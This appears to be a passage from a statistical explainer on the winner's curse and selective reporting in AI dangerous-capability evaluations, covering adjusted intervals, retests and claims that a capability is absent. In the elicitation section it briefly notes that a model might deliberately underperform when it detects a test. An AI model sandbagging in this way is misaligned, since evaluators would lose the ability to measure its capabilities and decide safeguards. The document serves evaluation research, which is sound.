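The largest adjustments were on tests with 50 tasks, and many specialised capability tests are about that size. On SWE-bench Verified, the adjustment was only 0.9 points, but seven of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025 were smaller than that.

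To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The average error in the top score was 2.38 points before adjustment and 0.73 after. The unadjusted error is larger than it would be on the full benchmarks because each half has fewer tasks. The adjustment corrects only for luck in the choice of tasks, so hidden variants, repeated attempts and selective reporting could inflate scores further.

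Searching for a good prompt adds another layer of selection. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, used automated search to improve prompts for 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They compared several ways of reporting the results. The simplest was to score every shortlisted prompt on the same questions and publish the highest score. This gave the following average excess over a reference score:

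| Subject | Random search | DSPy (an automatic prompt optimiser) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Law | 1.9 points | 1.0 point |

Only part of the excess comes from luck, because the reference score is an average across the shortlisted prompts that gives more weight to the better ones, and a prompt that really is the best can exceed it. Even so, the choice of reporting method could reverse the conclusion about whether a search had improved the model. For mathematics prompts found by random search, the highest score and the reference led to the same conclusion in only 21 of 44 comparisons.

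The SIREN method does not require a count of every prompt the search tried. After the search ends, it fixes a shortlist of prompts and takes a new set of questions. It uses half of these questions to set each prompt's weight and the other half to measure performance, then averages the results over ten different splits. SIREN agreed with the reference in 42 of the 44 comparisons, although the reference uses the same weighting rule, which favours SIREN. Its guarantee covers the shortlist but not the search that produced it. A laboratory could apply the same principle to a flagged run by fixing the setup and testing it once more on new questions. The original number of candidates would not bias the new score, as long as the laboratory published that score whatever it was.

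### From the highest score to a fixed threshold

Most of this evidence concerns the highest of several scores, whereas the laboratory in the running example publishes every score above a fixed threshold. Both rules favour lucky runs, but the number of candidates affects them differently.

Suppose every run has 100 attempts and a true success rate of 12%. If a laboratory publishes only its best run, the average published score rises with the number of runs, from about 16% with five runs to between 19% and 20% with 40. If it instead publishes every run with at least 20 successes, those runs score about 21% on average, whether it carried out one run or 1,000. More runs produce more false alarms but do not change their average inflation, so intervals designed for a known threshold can be calculated without knowing m.

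The inflation measured on leaderboards is also a poor guide to the inflation of flagged scores. The 0.9-point adjustment on SWE-bench Verified is about half the standard error of the top score. For a flagged run with a true rate of 12%, the 9-point inflation is nearly three standard errors. The difference arises because the flagged run had to cross a threshold far above its true rate, whereas a leaderboard winner only has to outscore close rivals.

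Candidates that are unlikely to be selected do little harm under either rule. Zrnic and Fithian (2022), in *Locally Simultaneous Inference*, use the data to identify which candidates could plausibly have been selected, and correct only for those. In their fixed-threshold example, an analyst reports a band around the parts of a 1,000-point series that rise above the threshold. Correcting only for parts near the threshold made the band about 1.5 times narrower than correcting for the whole series. A reader cannot use this method when the other scores are hidden, but it affects how to interpret a large m. A thousand hidden runs of weak models that could never reach 20 successes are less of a concern than 50 runs of models close to the threshold.

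Yang and Chen's results on correlation apply more directly. In their table, the correlation between variant and competitor was 0.5, so the margins have the same correlation as the variants' scores. The same formula then applies to a comparison with a fixed line, which has no sampling error. If the laboratory publishes a single run with 35 successes and every pair of hidden runs has a correlation of 0.56, the break-even count under the normal model rises from about 30 to about 60.

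A laboratory can also combine the two rules, for example by testing five snapshots, keeping the best score, and applying the threshold to it as though it came from one run. For a true rate of 12%, this raises the chance of a flag from 1.5% to about 7% if the errors are independent. If all 40 runs in the example were chosen this way, there would be 200 candidates. For the run with 35 successes, the adjusted interval excludes the 20% line only if there are no more than about 120 candidates. An interval based on all 200 would therefore include the line, although the published interval of 22–48% does not.

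## What does the false coverage rate say about runs that were not flagged?

The false coverage rate (FCR) does not measure anything about unflagged runs, because it is calculated only from published intervals. A run that falls short of the threshold cannot raise the FCR, however capable the model is.

### Dangerous runs that go unreported

Suppose one of the 40 candidate runs has a true success rate of 25%, well above the 20% line. About one time in ten, it will have 19 or fewer successes, and the laboratory will publish nothing about it. Its score in those cases averages between 17 and 18, about 7 points below the true rate. This is the reverse of the winner's curse. If four of the 40 runs had a true rate of 25%, there would be a 34% chance that at least one went unreported.

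Widening the published intervals does not change these figures, but moving the threshold does:

| Successes needed for a flag | Chance of flagging a run with a true rate of 12% | Chance of missing a run with a true rate of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 22% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 10% |
| 25 | 0.03% | 46% |

Raising the threshold to 25 nearly eliminates false alarms from the weaker model, but the laboratory then misses the stronger one almost half the time. More attempts can reduce both error rates. With 200 attempts and a threshold of 36 successes, each falls below 1%.

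### Which end of the interval is unsafe?

When a laboratory publishes only high scores, most of the published errors are overestimates, so the main risk is that an interval's lower limit is too high. The upper limit is less likely than usual to be too low. The lowest score the laboratory publishes is 20, and its interval ends at 27.8%, so no published upper limit is too low if the true rate is 27.8% or less.

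The pattern reverses if a laboratory publishes only reassuring scores, as Merck did in effect when it obscured worrying data about Vioxx. If the laboratory publishes a 95% interval only for runs with 19 or fewer successes, the highest interval it can publish, for 19 successes, is 11.3% to 26.7%, so no published interval can include a true rate of 27%.

| True success rate | Chance of 19 or fewer successes | Coverage with only these runs published |
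|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46% | 90% |
| 25% | 10% | 62% |
| 26% | 7% | 39% |
| 27% | 4% | 0% |
| 30% | 0.9% | 0% |

The Benjamini–Yekutieli adjustment does little to improve coverage for the most dangerous runs in this list. If 36 of the 40 runs have reassuring scores, the required level is 1 − 36 × .05/40, or 95.5%. The interval for 19 successes then ends at 26.9% instead of 26.7%, so whenever the laboratory publishes a run with a true rate of 27%, the interval still misses that rate. The FCR can stay within its limit because that run is only one of about 36 in the report, even though it may be the only one that matters for a safety decision.

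### Which error costs more?

The case for caution is that a laboratory can end an unnecessary delay but may be unable to undo a release. Once it publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw the copies or monitor their use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes one response, *safety buffers*, which means setting a test's pass mark below the level of capability that would cause severe harm.

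False alarms also do harm, because they delay useful products, take up experts' time and can make people ignore later warnings. Suppose one of the 40 runs has a true rate of 25% and the other 39 have a true rate of 12%. With a threshold of 15, the laboratory would flag the dangerous run almost every time, along with eight or nine harmless ones on average. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) lists, among the barriers to effective testing, the dismissal of early warnings as false positives. It warns that staff under a tight deadline may put their effort into justifying the dismissal.

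Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a rule for deciding when to release a model. If releasing an unsafe model would be L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to L. The developer calculates these odds by taking the prior odds, multiplying by the probability of the test result for an unsafe model, and dividing by its probability for a safe one.

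In the running example, we can treat 25% as the unsafe rate and 12% as the safe one, and assume they are equally likely before the test. The chance of avoiding a flag is 10% at the unsafe rate and 98.5% at the safe rate, so an unflagged result lowers the odds of danger to about 1 to 10. Those odds are low enough to justify release if an unsafe release is five times as bad as a delay, but not if it is 100 times as bad.

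The actual score is much more informative than the absence of a flag:

| Successes | Odds that the true rate is 25% rather than 12% |
|---|---|
| 19 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 17 | 1 to 2.2 |
| 14 | 1 to 32 |
| 12 | 1 to 190 |

A run with 19 successes is not flagged, even though its score is better evidence for the unsafe rate than for the safe one. Publishing all runs would let readers see this.

The calculation depends on L, which nobody knows precisely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing thresholds for misuse on expected harm, which is the number of attempted attacks multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success. On this measure, missing a dangerous run does more expected harm when many people have access to the model. But Anterola, Ball and colleagues had to use their own illustrative values for several quantities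 for cyberattacks, and they found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

### What would show that a capability is absent?

A laboratory that claims a model lacks a capability needs an upper limit on the true success rate. A one-sided 95% bound is the natural choice, since it sets only an upper limit, with a 5% chance that the limit is too low. Knowing only that a run was not flagged supports a weak bound. A run with a true rate of about 27% would go unflagged 5% of the time, so a reader can conclude that the rate is below about 27%, but not that it is below 20%.

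With no successes in n attempts, the bound is the rate at which n straight failures would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 100 attempts, this gives 2.95%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of attempts. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with warning in 1983 that observing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

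The number of clean attempts a laboratory needs grows quickly as the rate it wants to rule out gets smaller:

| Rate to rule out | Attempts needed, with no successes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so a clean result on it could not rule out a harm rate of 0.1%. For more common harms, a clean result can be strong evidence. After 520 prompts with no harmful output, the odds of a 1% harm rate against a 0.5% rate fall about fourteenfold, while the odds of a 0.1% rate against a 0.05% rate fall by only 23%.

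An upper limit on the success rate per attempt may also offer little reassurance if an attacker can try many times. At a true rate of 2.95%, another 100 independent attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time. For tasks with several stages, the risk also depends on whether a failed attempt sends the agent back to the start. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a test in which Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of four stages. It calculated how many further attempts could be allowed while keeping the chance of completing the whole task at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The limit was 185 attempts if every failure sent the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent kept its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a stage in real use than it was in the test.

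*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats a claim of absence as a one-sided hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the true success rate is at or above a safety threshold, and the laboratory may claim absence only if the results reject it. For a 20% threshold and 100 attempts, an exact test at the 5% level requires 13 or fewer successes. A run with 14 to 19 successes is below the threshold and so is not flagged, but it does not support a claim of absence.

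Power, in this setting, is the chance that the test will support the claim when it is true. These figures apply the exact test to the running example:

| True success rate | Power with 100 attempts | Power with 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 99% |
| 12% | 69% | 92% |
| 15% | 35% | 55% |

A laboratory should calculate a test's power before running it, because a small test may be unable to support the claim even if the model is safe. If a model fails all ten of ten attempts, the upper limit on its success rate is still 26%, so a test of that size cannot establish a rate below 20%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent had too little power to support the policy claims made from them.

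Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a sequential version based on Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares two rates fixed in advance. Suppose a laboratory compares 20% with 12% and allows a 5% chance of error in each direction. After every attempt, it calculates how much more likely the results so far are at 12% than at 20%. Each failure multiplies this ratio by 0.88/0.80 = 1.1, and each success multiplies it by 0.12/0.20 = 0.6. The laboratory concludes that the rate is below 20% if the ratio reaches 19, and gives up the claim if it falls to 1/19. If the model failed every attempt, the test would end after 31 attempts. They report that the sequential version saves up to 40% of trials on average when the capability is absent.

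Testing several capabilities requires another correction, because each test adds a chance of false reassurance. Versions of the Bonferroni and Simes corrections exist for this purpose. With five capabilities, the Bonferroni version allows a 1% error rate for each, which raises the upper limit after 100 straight failures from 3% to 4.5%.

### When a weak test hides the capability

All these limits apply to the success rate in the setup the laboratory tested. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for example through better prompts, tools or more computing time. If elicitation is weak, scores will be too low, and no confidence interval corrects for this because it is centred on the wrong quantity.

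Suppose a model could succeed in 30% of attempts with good tools, but the laboratory's setup lowers its success rate to 15%. The model has an 11% chance of reaching the threshold of 20 successes in 100 attempts. More attempts make a flag even less likely, as they do with a faulty grader. With 1,000 attempts and the same 20% threshold, the laboratory would almost never flag the model.

The effect can be large. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models solved about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). An evaluation with a smaller budget would have recorded them all as failures. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a METR finding that, on certain agentic tasks, changes in elicitation affected measured capability much more than changes in model version did.

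Researchers often describe a capability score as a lower bound, because a success proves that the model can do the task but a failure may reflect the setup. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) applies this to developers' own evaluations and concedes that this is the best argument for restricting access, because a developer that cannot tell what others will get out of its model has reason to limit who can use it. This lower bound differs from the lower limit of a confidence interval, which can be too high by chance alone.

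Kaur recommends running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability, as a positive control. If the procedure finds nothing in that model either, a clean result on the new model is weak evidence that it lacks the capability. The laboratory also needs to know how often the procedure gets a harmful result from a safe model. Suppose it gets one from 90% of unsafe models. If it gets one from 10% of safe models, a clean result cuts the odds that the new model is unsafe ninefold. If it gets one from 85% of safe models, a clean result cuts those odds by only a third.

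A positive control can still mislead if the new model, unlike the reference model, deliberately underperforms when it detects a test. A large safety margin gives some protection against this and other elicitation failures. AISI considers an argument from inability good evidence for models with low enough capabilities, but says confidence in it should decrease as scores approach the threshold. By that standard, a laboratory should be far less reassured by 19 successes than by two.

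### When a lucky score makes a later test more cautious

The winner's curse can also make a false claim less likely, if the inflated score is the one a new model has to beat. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, study a developer that tests several versions of a model on the same questions, keeps the highest scorer (the parent) and trains an update of it (the child). The developer then asks whether the child is better than the parent.

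Reusing the parent's recorded answers saves money because only the child has to answer those questions. With 256 new evaluations, the developer can compare the models on 256 old questions or on 128 new ones that both must answer. The winner's curse probably inflates the parent's score on the old questions, but this makes the child's improvement look smaller, so the developer is less likely to approve a useless update.

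Chen and Li turn this intuition into an exact guarantee with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. Such a question is a repair if the child gets it right and a regression if the parent does. If the child is no better overall, each of these questions is at most 50% likely to be a repair. The developer calculates the probability that a fair coin, flipped once for each of these questions, would give at least as many heads as there are repairs, and approves the update only if that probability is at most 5%. Five repairs and no regressions pass because the probability is 3.1%, but four repairs and no regressions fail because it is 6.3%.

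In the proof, changing a regression to a repair means changing the parent's answer from right to wrong, which lowers the parent's score and makes it less likely to have won the selection. An excess of repairs is therefore no more likely given that the parent won than it would be without selection. The chance of approving a child that is no better than its parent stays at or below 5%, whichever parent won.

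The theorem has several conditions:

- The questions are independent draws from one population, and any new questions come from the same population.
- Every answer is marked right or wrong by the same rule in both stages.
- The parent is the model with the highest score, with a rule for ties fixed in advance.
- The developer fixes the method of updating each possible parent before seeing the scores on the selection questions.

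The models' answers to the same question may be correlated in any way. The last condition is not met if a developer tries several updates and keeps the one that does best on the old questions. In Chen and Li's example with two equally useless updates and 19 questions, this selection raises the false-approval rate to 5.3%.

They tested the method on updates to two small language models, some trained to help and others trained in ways likely to cause forgetting or overfitting. The comparison method used only new questions, with the same budget:

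| Task | Method | Helpful recipes approved | Harmful recipes approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bank customers' queries | Reused answers | 22 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Classifying bank customers' queries | New questions only | 21 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Producing inflected forms of words | Reused answers | 26 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| Producing inflected forms of words | New questions only | 28 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

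The one approved update from a harmful recipe improved accuracy on separate test questions. Neither experiment showed a clear difference in final accuracy between the methods. In a retrospective analysis of 112 earlier updates, all improvements on separate test questions, reuse did better, approving 99 compared with 86. In the main comparisons, the reused questions understated the updates' gains by an average of 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points.

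This caution applies only to claims that the child is better. If a laboratory wants to know whether an update has strengthened a dangerous capability, understating the gain makes it more likely to miss the danger. The winner's curse also makes safety training on a flagged model look more effective than it is. Suppose a flagged run scored 21% but had a true rate of 12%. If the training does nothing, a new run will average 12%, and the laboratory may conclude that the training removed 9 points of capability. The laboratory can avoid this error by rerunning the original model alongside the retrained one and comparing the two new scores.

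## Which other methods handle selection, and when are they better?

The Benjamini–Yekutieli adjustment widens every reported interval by the same factor, however far the score is above the threshold. Conditional intervals instead account for how easily each score could have crossed the threshold by luck. Simultaneous intervals limit the chance that any interval in a report is wrong. A laboratory can also set the flagged score aside and publish a retest, or use a Bayesian prior to pull high scores back towards those of a typical run.

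| Method | 24 successes | 35 successes | What the calculation requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 16–32% | 26–44% | The score alone |
| FCR-adjusted | 12–36% | 22–48% | Numbers of candidate and reported runs |
| Conditional | 6–32% | 25–44% | The threshold |
| Hybrid (conditional, with a cap on length) | 8–32% | 25–45% | The threshold and the number of candidates |
| Simultaneous (Bonferroni) | 10–38% | 20–50% | The number of candidates |
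| Retest, if it repeats the score | 16–32% | 26–44% | New attempts |
| Bayesian, narrow prior | 13–25% | 17–31% | A prior for the true rates |
| Bayesian, wide prior | 14–30% | 22–39% | A prior for the true rates |

All the figures use the normal approximation and a 5% error rate. Most retests of flagged runs would score lower than the original, so their intervals would usually be lower than the table shows.

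### Conditional intervals

Suppose a score X is normally distributed around the true rate θ with standard error σ, and the laboratory publishes it only if it is at least c. Among published scores, the chance of a score of x or more is

P(X ≥ x | X ≥ c) = [1 − Φ((x − θ)/σ)] / [1 − Φ((c − θ)/σ)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 95% conditional interval contains every θ for which this chance lies between 2.5% and 97.5%.

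For the run with 24 successes, σ is 4.27 points and c is 20. The unadjusted interval starts at 15.6% because a run with that true rate would score 24 or more only 2.5% of the time. But such a run would be published only 15% of the time, so scores of 24 or more would make up 16% of its published scores. The conditional interval therefore extends down to 6.2%. At that rate, about one run in 1,600 would score 20 or more and about one in 64,000 would score 24 or more, so scores of 24 or more would make up 2.5% of published scores.

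For the run with 35 successes, the unadjusted interval has a lower limit of 25.7%. If the true rate were 25.7%, a run would cross the threshold 88% of the time, so conditioning on publication lowers the limit only to 25.4%.

The conditional and FCR-adjusted lower limits cross at about 27 successes:

| Successes | Unadjusted lower limit | FCR-adjusted | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 14% | 10% | −10% |
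| 24 | 16% | 12% | 6% |
| 26 | 17% | 14% | 13% |
| 28 | 19% | 15% | 17% |
| 35 | 26% | 22% | 25% |

A true rate cannot be negative, so in practice the interval for 22 successes starts at zero. The normal formula also exaggerates the problem, because it keeps the standard error at about 4 points for true rates near 6%, where the correct value is 2.4 points. An exact binomial version of the conditional interval for 24 successes runs from 10.5% to about 33.5%. The exact version is the better choice for a laboratory that has success counts.

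The guarantee is stronger than control of the false coverage rate (FCR). With a fixed threshold, each flagged run's interval has at least 95% coverage conditional on being flagged, whatever the true rate. If the true rate is 12%, the exact version contains it in 98% of published cases. When the runs are independent, the expected share of published intervals that miss the true rate is also at most 5% among batches that produce a report, so the guarantee holds even when flags are rare.

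Some questions need this stronger guarantee. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trial that selects drug A as its most promising treatment. Someone asking how well drug A works needs coverage in the cases where drug A was selected, not just on average over all the drugs the trial might have selected. A decision about one flagged model similarly needs coverage in the cases where that model was flagged.

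### Why conditional intervals can be extremely long

A score just above the threshold contains almost no information about how low the true rate might be. Every published score is at least 20, so a reader would expect a score of 20 from any weak model that crossed by luck. Under the normal formula, the lower limit for such a score is roughly 3.7σ²/(x − c) below the threshold. For 21 successes, the limit is about −40%, and it falls without bound as x approaches c.

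Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018), in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints*, proved that the average length of these intervals is infinite whenever selection cuts off the distribution on one side, as a minimum score does. Scores very close to the threshold are uncommon, but their intervals are long enough to make the average infinite. For the longest intervals, length grows like 1/(1 − κ), where κ is the share of intervals that are shorter, so the 99th percentile of length is about ten times the 90th. The average is finite for success rates because they can't fall below zero, but it might be infinite for a capability index or a difference between two models.

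When the rule is to report the best of several candidates, a close runner-up causes the same trouble, because its score acts as the threshold. With a fixed threshold, the other runs' scores make no difference. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives a simple form of the conditional test for the best candidate, which rejects the null hypothesis only if the smallest p-value is less than α times the next smallest. At α = 0.1, p-values of 0.0001 and 0.0002 would fail this test, although a Bonferroni correction for 40 candidates would find both significant.

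In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2018) compared the widths of conventional and conditional intervals for economic mobility in US neighbourhoods. They selected the top neighbourhoods in each of 50 areas and calculated intervals for the average mobility of those neighbourhoods. The conventional intervals were 1.1 percentile points wide on average, and the conditional intervals were 21.5.

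Their remedy is a hybrid interval, which averaged 3.6 points. It starts with a very reliable simultaneous interval as an outer limit, then builds a conditional interval assuming the true value lies inside that limit. The outer interval uses a tenth of the permitted error, and the conditional step uses the rest. In the running example, 99.5% simultaneous intervals for all 40 runs give 24 successes outer limits of 8% and 40%, and the hybrid interval is 8–32%. For 22 successes, the hybrid lower limit is 6%, compared with −10% for the conditional interval.

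*Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out that, with the cap, the hybrid gives up conditional coverage and guarantees coverage only on average. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) adds that, because the hybrid splits its error budget, it never quite returns to the unadjusted interval, even when the winner is obvious. In the table, this makes the interval for the run with 35 successes less than a point wider. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid by default and the conditional interval only where someone needs conditional coverage.

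Another remedy is to add random noise to the scores before selecting. *A (tight) upper bound for the length of confidence intervals* (2020) proves that the conditional intervals then have a maximum length. This is because a run that scores near the threshold may have cleared it by more than a little once the noise was added. Suppose the laboratory adds noise with a standard deviation of 4.3 points (one standard error) and flags a run if its noisy score reaches 20. If the run with 24 successes still qualifies, its conditional interval is 12–32% instead of 6–32%.

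However, the noise makes the flags less accurate. A run with a true rate of 12% would be flagged about 7% of the time instead of 1.5%, and a run with a true rate of 25% would go unflagged about 21% of the time instead of 10%. A laboratory could accept these extra errors when deciding which intervals to publish, but it should still use the original scores to decide which models need safeguards.

Interval width also depends on how the analyst uses the noise. *Data thinning* splits each estimate into two independent noisy estimates, one for selection and one for the interval. In simulations from *Inference after selection on randomized p-values*, data thinning's intervals were always 41% wider than unadjusted ones. Methods that use all the information left after selection had intervals of ordinary width when the true effect was large.

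Bakshi and colleagues describe a method that sets the amount of noise automatically when the top k candidates are reported. The user states how much selection quality to give up, and the method draws the winners at random, with probabilities that favour high scores. In one comparison, standard conditional intervals were almost six times as long as theirs, and the randomised selection was nearly as good as choosing the highest scores. They list ranking models on leaderboards as one use of the method.

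### Using the threshold to narrow FCR intervals

Conditional intervals can also replace the 2005 intervals when a report's only aim is to control the FCR. In *Selection adjusted confidence intervals with more power to determine the sign* (2013), Weinstein, Fithian and Benjamini developed three such methods for estimates that pass a threshold. They favour the conditional quasi-conventional interval, which extends further towards zero than away from it and approaches the unadjusted interval when the estimate is far above the threshold.

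The method is designed so that its interval can establish the direction of an effect, by excluding values of the opposite sign, even when the estimate is only moderately beyond the threshold. The paper introducing it also shows that the FCR guarantee holds for many common procedures that set the threshold from the data, and demonstrates the method on about 14,000 correlations between hormone changes and brain activity in people watching stressful film clips.

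The length problem is milder when selection keeps extreme estimates in both directions. Kivaranovic and Leeb showed that the length of the standard conditional interval is then at most the ordinary length plus the width of the gap between the two cut-offs. For example, if researchers report every estimate more than two standard errors from zero, no interval is longer than about eight standard errors, or twice the usual length. This limit does not apply when a laboratory flags only high scores.

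Weinstein and Yekutieli apply the 2005 adjustment to a different kind of interval. Their procedure reports as many intervals as possible that lie wholly on one side of a chosen line. Suppose the line is 20% and, of the four flagged runs, only the one with 35 successes comes close to having an interval above it. With one report out of 40, the required level is 99.875%. The symmetric interval at that level starts at 19.6%, so the laboratory would report nothing. A one-sided lower bound at the same level is 20.6%, which is above the line, but it sets no upper limit. Weinstein and Yekutieli construct intervals between these two types, which can exclude the line on almost as little evidence as the one-sided bound needs and still have limited length.

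### When every interval has to be right

The FCR is an average over the whole report, so controlling it guarantees nothing about a smaller set of results that a reader picks from the report. Benjamini, Hechtlinger and Stark (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters*, describe researchers who screen many drug molecules, look closely at the ten most promising, and take one or two into further experiments. Controlling the FCR for the ten does not control it for those one or two.

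Simultaneous intervals avoid this problem. With Bonferroni intervals, a reader can concentrate on any of the flagged runs, for any reason, without recalculating.

A decision needs this protection when one wrong interval would make it wrong. For example, a laboratory might release several flagged models together if all their upper limits are below some danger level. Limiting the expected share of misses to 5% would not be enough here, because a single underestimated model could cause the harm. For a survey meant to give readers a general picture, the narrower FCR-adjusted intervals are more useful.

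If the laboratory publishes only four of the 40 candidates, it doesn't need to protect all 40. Benjamini and colleagues propose intervals that are simultaneous over the selected, which means that the probability that any reported interval misses its true value is at most 5%. Bonferroni intervals meet this standard, but intervals that take the selection rule into account can be shorter. When the rule is to report the k highest estimates and k is small compared with the number of candidates, the intervals Benjamini and colleagues propose are much narrower than the usual simultaneous ones.

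With a fixed threshold and independent runs, conditional intervals can meet the standard if the error rate is divided among the flagged runs. For four flagged runs, each interval needs a level of 1 − .05/4, or 98.75%. This gives 0–35% for the run with 24 successes and 22–47% for the run with 35. The interval for the run with 35 successes is clearly above the 20% line, which its Bonferroni interval narrowly includes. The interval for the run with 24 has no lower limit above 0.

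Benjamini and colleagues also found a case where the interval does not need to be widened. If a laboratory tests two snapshots and publishes the higher score, the ordinary 95% interval still has 95% coverage, provided that the errors are symmetric and follow the same distribution. For two equally good snapshots with independent errors, the chance that the published interval lies entirely above the true score rises from 2.5% to 4.94%, while the chance that it lies entirely below falls from 2.5% to 0.06%, so the total is still exactly 5%. The published score is still inflated on average, and nearly all the misses are overestimates. With three equally good snapshots, the total rises to 7.3%.

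### Retesting the flagged runs

Collecting new data is the simplest way to remove the selection effect. The laboratory uses the first round only to decide which runs to retest, then publishes the retest scores with ordinary 95% intervals. These intervals need no adjustment for the number of candidates or for correlation between the original runs.

Retesting adds few attempts if few runs are flagged. Four retests of 100 attempts each add 400 to the original 4,000. The laboratory would have to roughly double the length of every run to make the FCR-adjusted intervals as narrow as ordinary ones. Retesting also helps when the selection rule was informal, because nobody has to reconstruct what the laboratory would have done with other results.

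The laboratory has to publish every retest, because publishing only the ones that reach 20 again would be a new selection rule. It also has to leave the original attempts out of the new score.

Splitting the existing attempts is a poor substitute. Suppose the laboratory flags a run if it has 10 or more successes in its first 50 attempts, and computes the interval from the other 50. A run with a true rate of 12% is flagged 7% of the time, and one with a true rate of 25% goes unflagged 16% of the time. The published intervals are also about 41% wider than those from all 100 attempts. Andrews and colleagues saw a similar loss in simulations of a job-training trial, where using half the data to choose the best site lowered the average benefit at the chosen site by more than a quarter.

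### Why new random seeds are not enough

A laboratory might save effort by rerunning the flagged model on the same tasks with new random seeds. This is a proper retest only if the aim is to estimate performance on those exact tasks. Otherwise some of the original luck remains, because those tasks may happen to favour the model.

The amount that remains depends on ρ, the share of the score's variance that comes from the choice of tasks. On average, a retest on the same tasks keeps a fraction ρ of the original excess:

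expected retest score = true rate + ρ × (first score − true rate).

Flagged runs with a true rate of 12% score about 21% on average. If ρ is 0.5, a retest with new seeds averages about 16.5%, and an ordinary 95% interval around the retest score misses the true rate roughly one time in seven. If the model gives the same answers every time, ρ is 1 and the retest reproduces the inflated score.

The laboratory could avoid this by holding back some tasks for retesting flagged runs, but new tasks would not remove errors caused by the grader or the prompt.

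### What a disappointing retest means

When a retest score is lower than the flagged one, a laboratory may want to know whether luck alone explains the fall. Andrews and colleagues give a forecast interval that allows for sampling error in both tests and for the fact that the first score had to cross the threshold. For 24 successes, the ordinary prediction interval for a retest is 12–36%, but the conditional forecast interval is 5–36%, so a retest score of 10% would need no further explanation. For 35 successes, both intervals are 22–48%, so a retest score of 15% would suggest that something had changed, such as the model, the tasks or the grader.

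They applied the idea to JOBSTART, a trial of job training for people who had left school early. Only one of the 13 sites, San Jose, had a large and statistically significant effect on earnings, at more than $6,500 per person over two years. The US Department of Labor then tried to reproduce that programme at 12 other sites, where the estimated effect was −$1,135.

Andrews and colleagues concluded that the programmes' effects really had differed, although the winner's curse was a plausible explanation. In simulations based on the trial, the conventional 95% interval for the best site contained the true effect only about 80% of the time. But San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimate by at most $3, and the forecast intervals excluded the later results. The standard errors are partly reconstructed, because the original report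 did not give them, but they would have to be at least 72% larger to reverse the conclusion.

### Bayesian shrinkage

If a Bayesian analysis uses a normal prior with mean μ and standard deviation τ for the true rates of runs like these, the updated estimate for a run with score x is

w × x + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The estimate lies between the score and the prior mean. It is closer to the prior mean when the score is noisy or when true rates vary little between runs.

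If the prior has a mean of 12% and a standard deviation of 5 points, about four runs in 40 would be flagged. With this prior, the run with 24 successes has a w of 0.58, an estimate of 19%, and a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 13–25%. This interval is narrower than the unadjusted one because the prior adds information, and its centre is 5 points lower.

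For the run with 35 successes, the same prior lowers the estimate to 24% and gives an interval of 17–31%. This probably shrinks the estimate too much. Under that prior, there is only about a 1% chance that any of the 40 runs would score 35 or more, so the score is evidence that the prior is wrong. With a prior standard deviation of 10 points, the estimate is 31% and the interval is 22–39%. A prior that allowed for a few exceptional runs would shrink ordinary flagged scores strongly and very high ones less.

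A laboratory can estimate the prior from all 40 scores using empirical Bayes. A reader who sees only the four flagged scores cannot safely do this, because their average is far above that of a typical run. Even with complete data, the shape of the prior matters. Andrews and colleagues tested empirical Bayes intervals with a normal prior on the neighbourhood data, which that prior fitted imperfectly. Coverage ranged from 1% to just over 80% across areas.

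### Do Bayesian intervals need adjusting for selection?

In the traditional Bayesian view, as the statistician Philip Dawid described it in 1994, selection, like optional stopping, does not change the posterior (the updated distribution), which already takes all the data into account. Dawid found this conclusion uncomfortable and argued that common priors build in unreasonably strong assumptions.

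Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, disputes the general rule with an example about students. Ability and test error both have a standard deviation of 1, the average ability is 0, and a college admits everyone who scores above 0. A professor estimates the ability of an admitted student who scored 1 as 0.5, with no correction for admission. Suppose instead that a school teacher must predict every student's ability, but always from a score above 0. Weak students then have lucky scores too, so the right estimate for a score of 1 is only 0.10.

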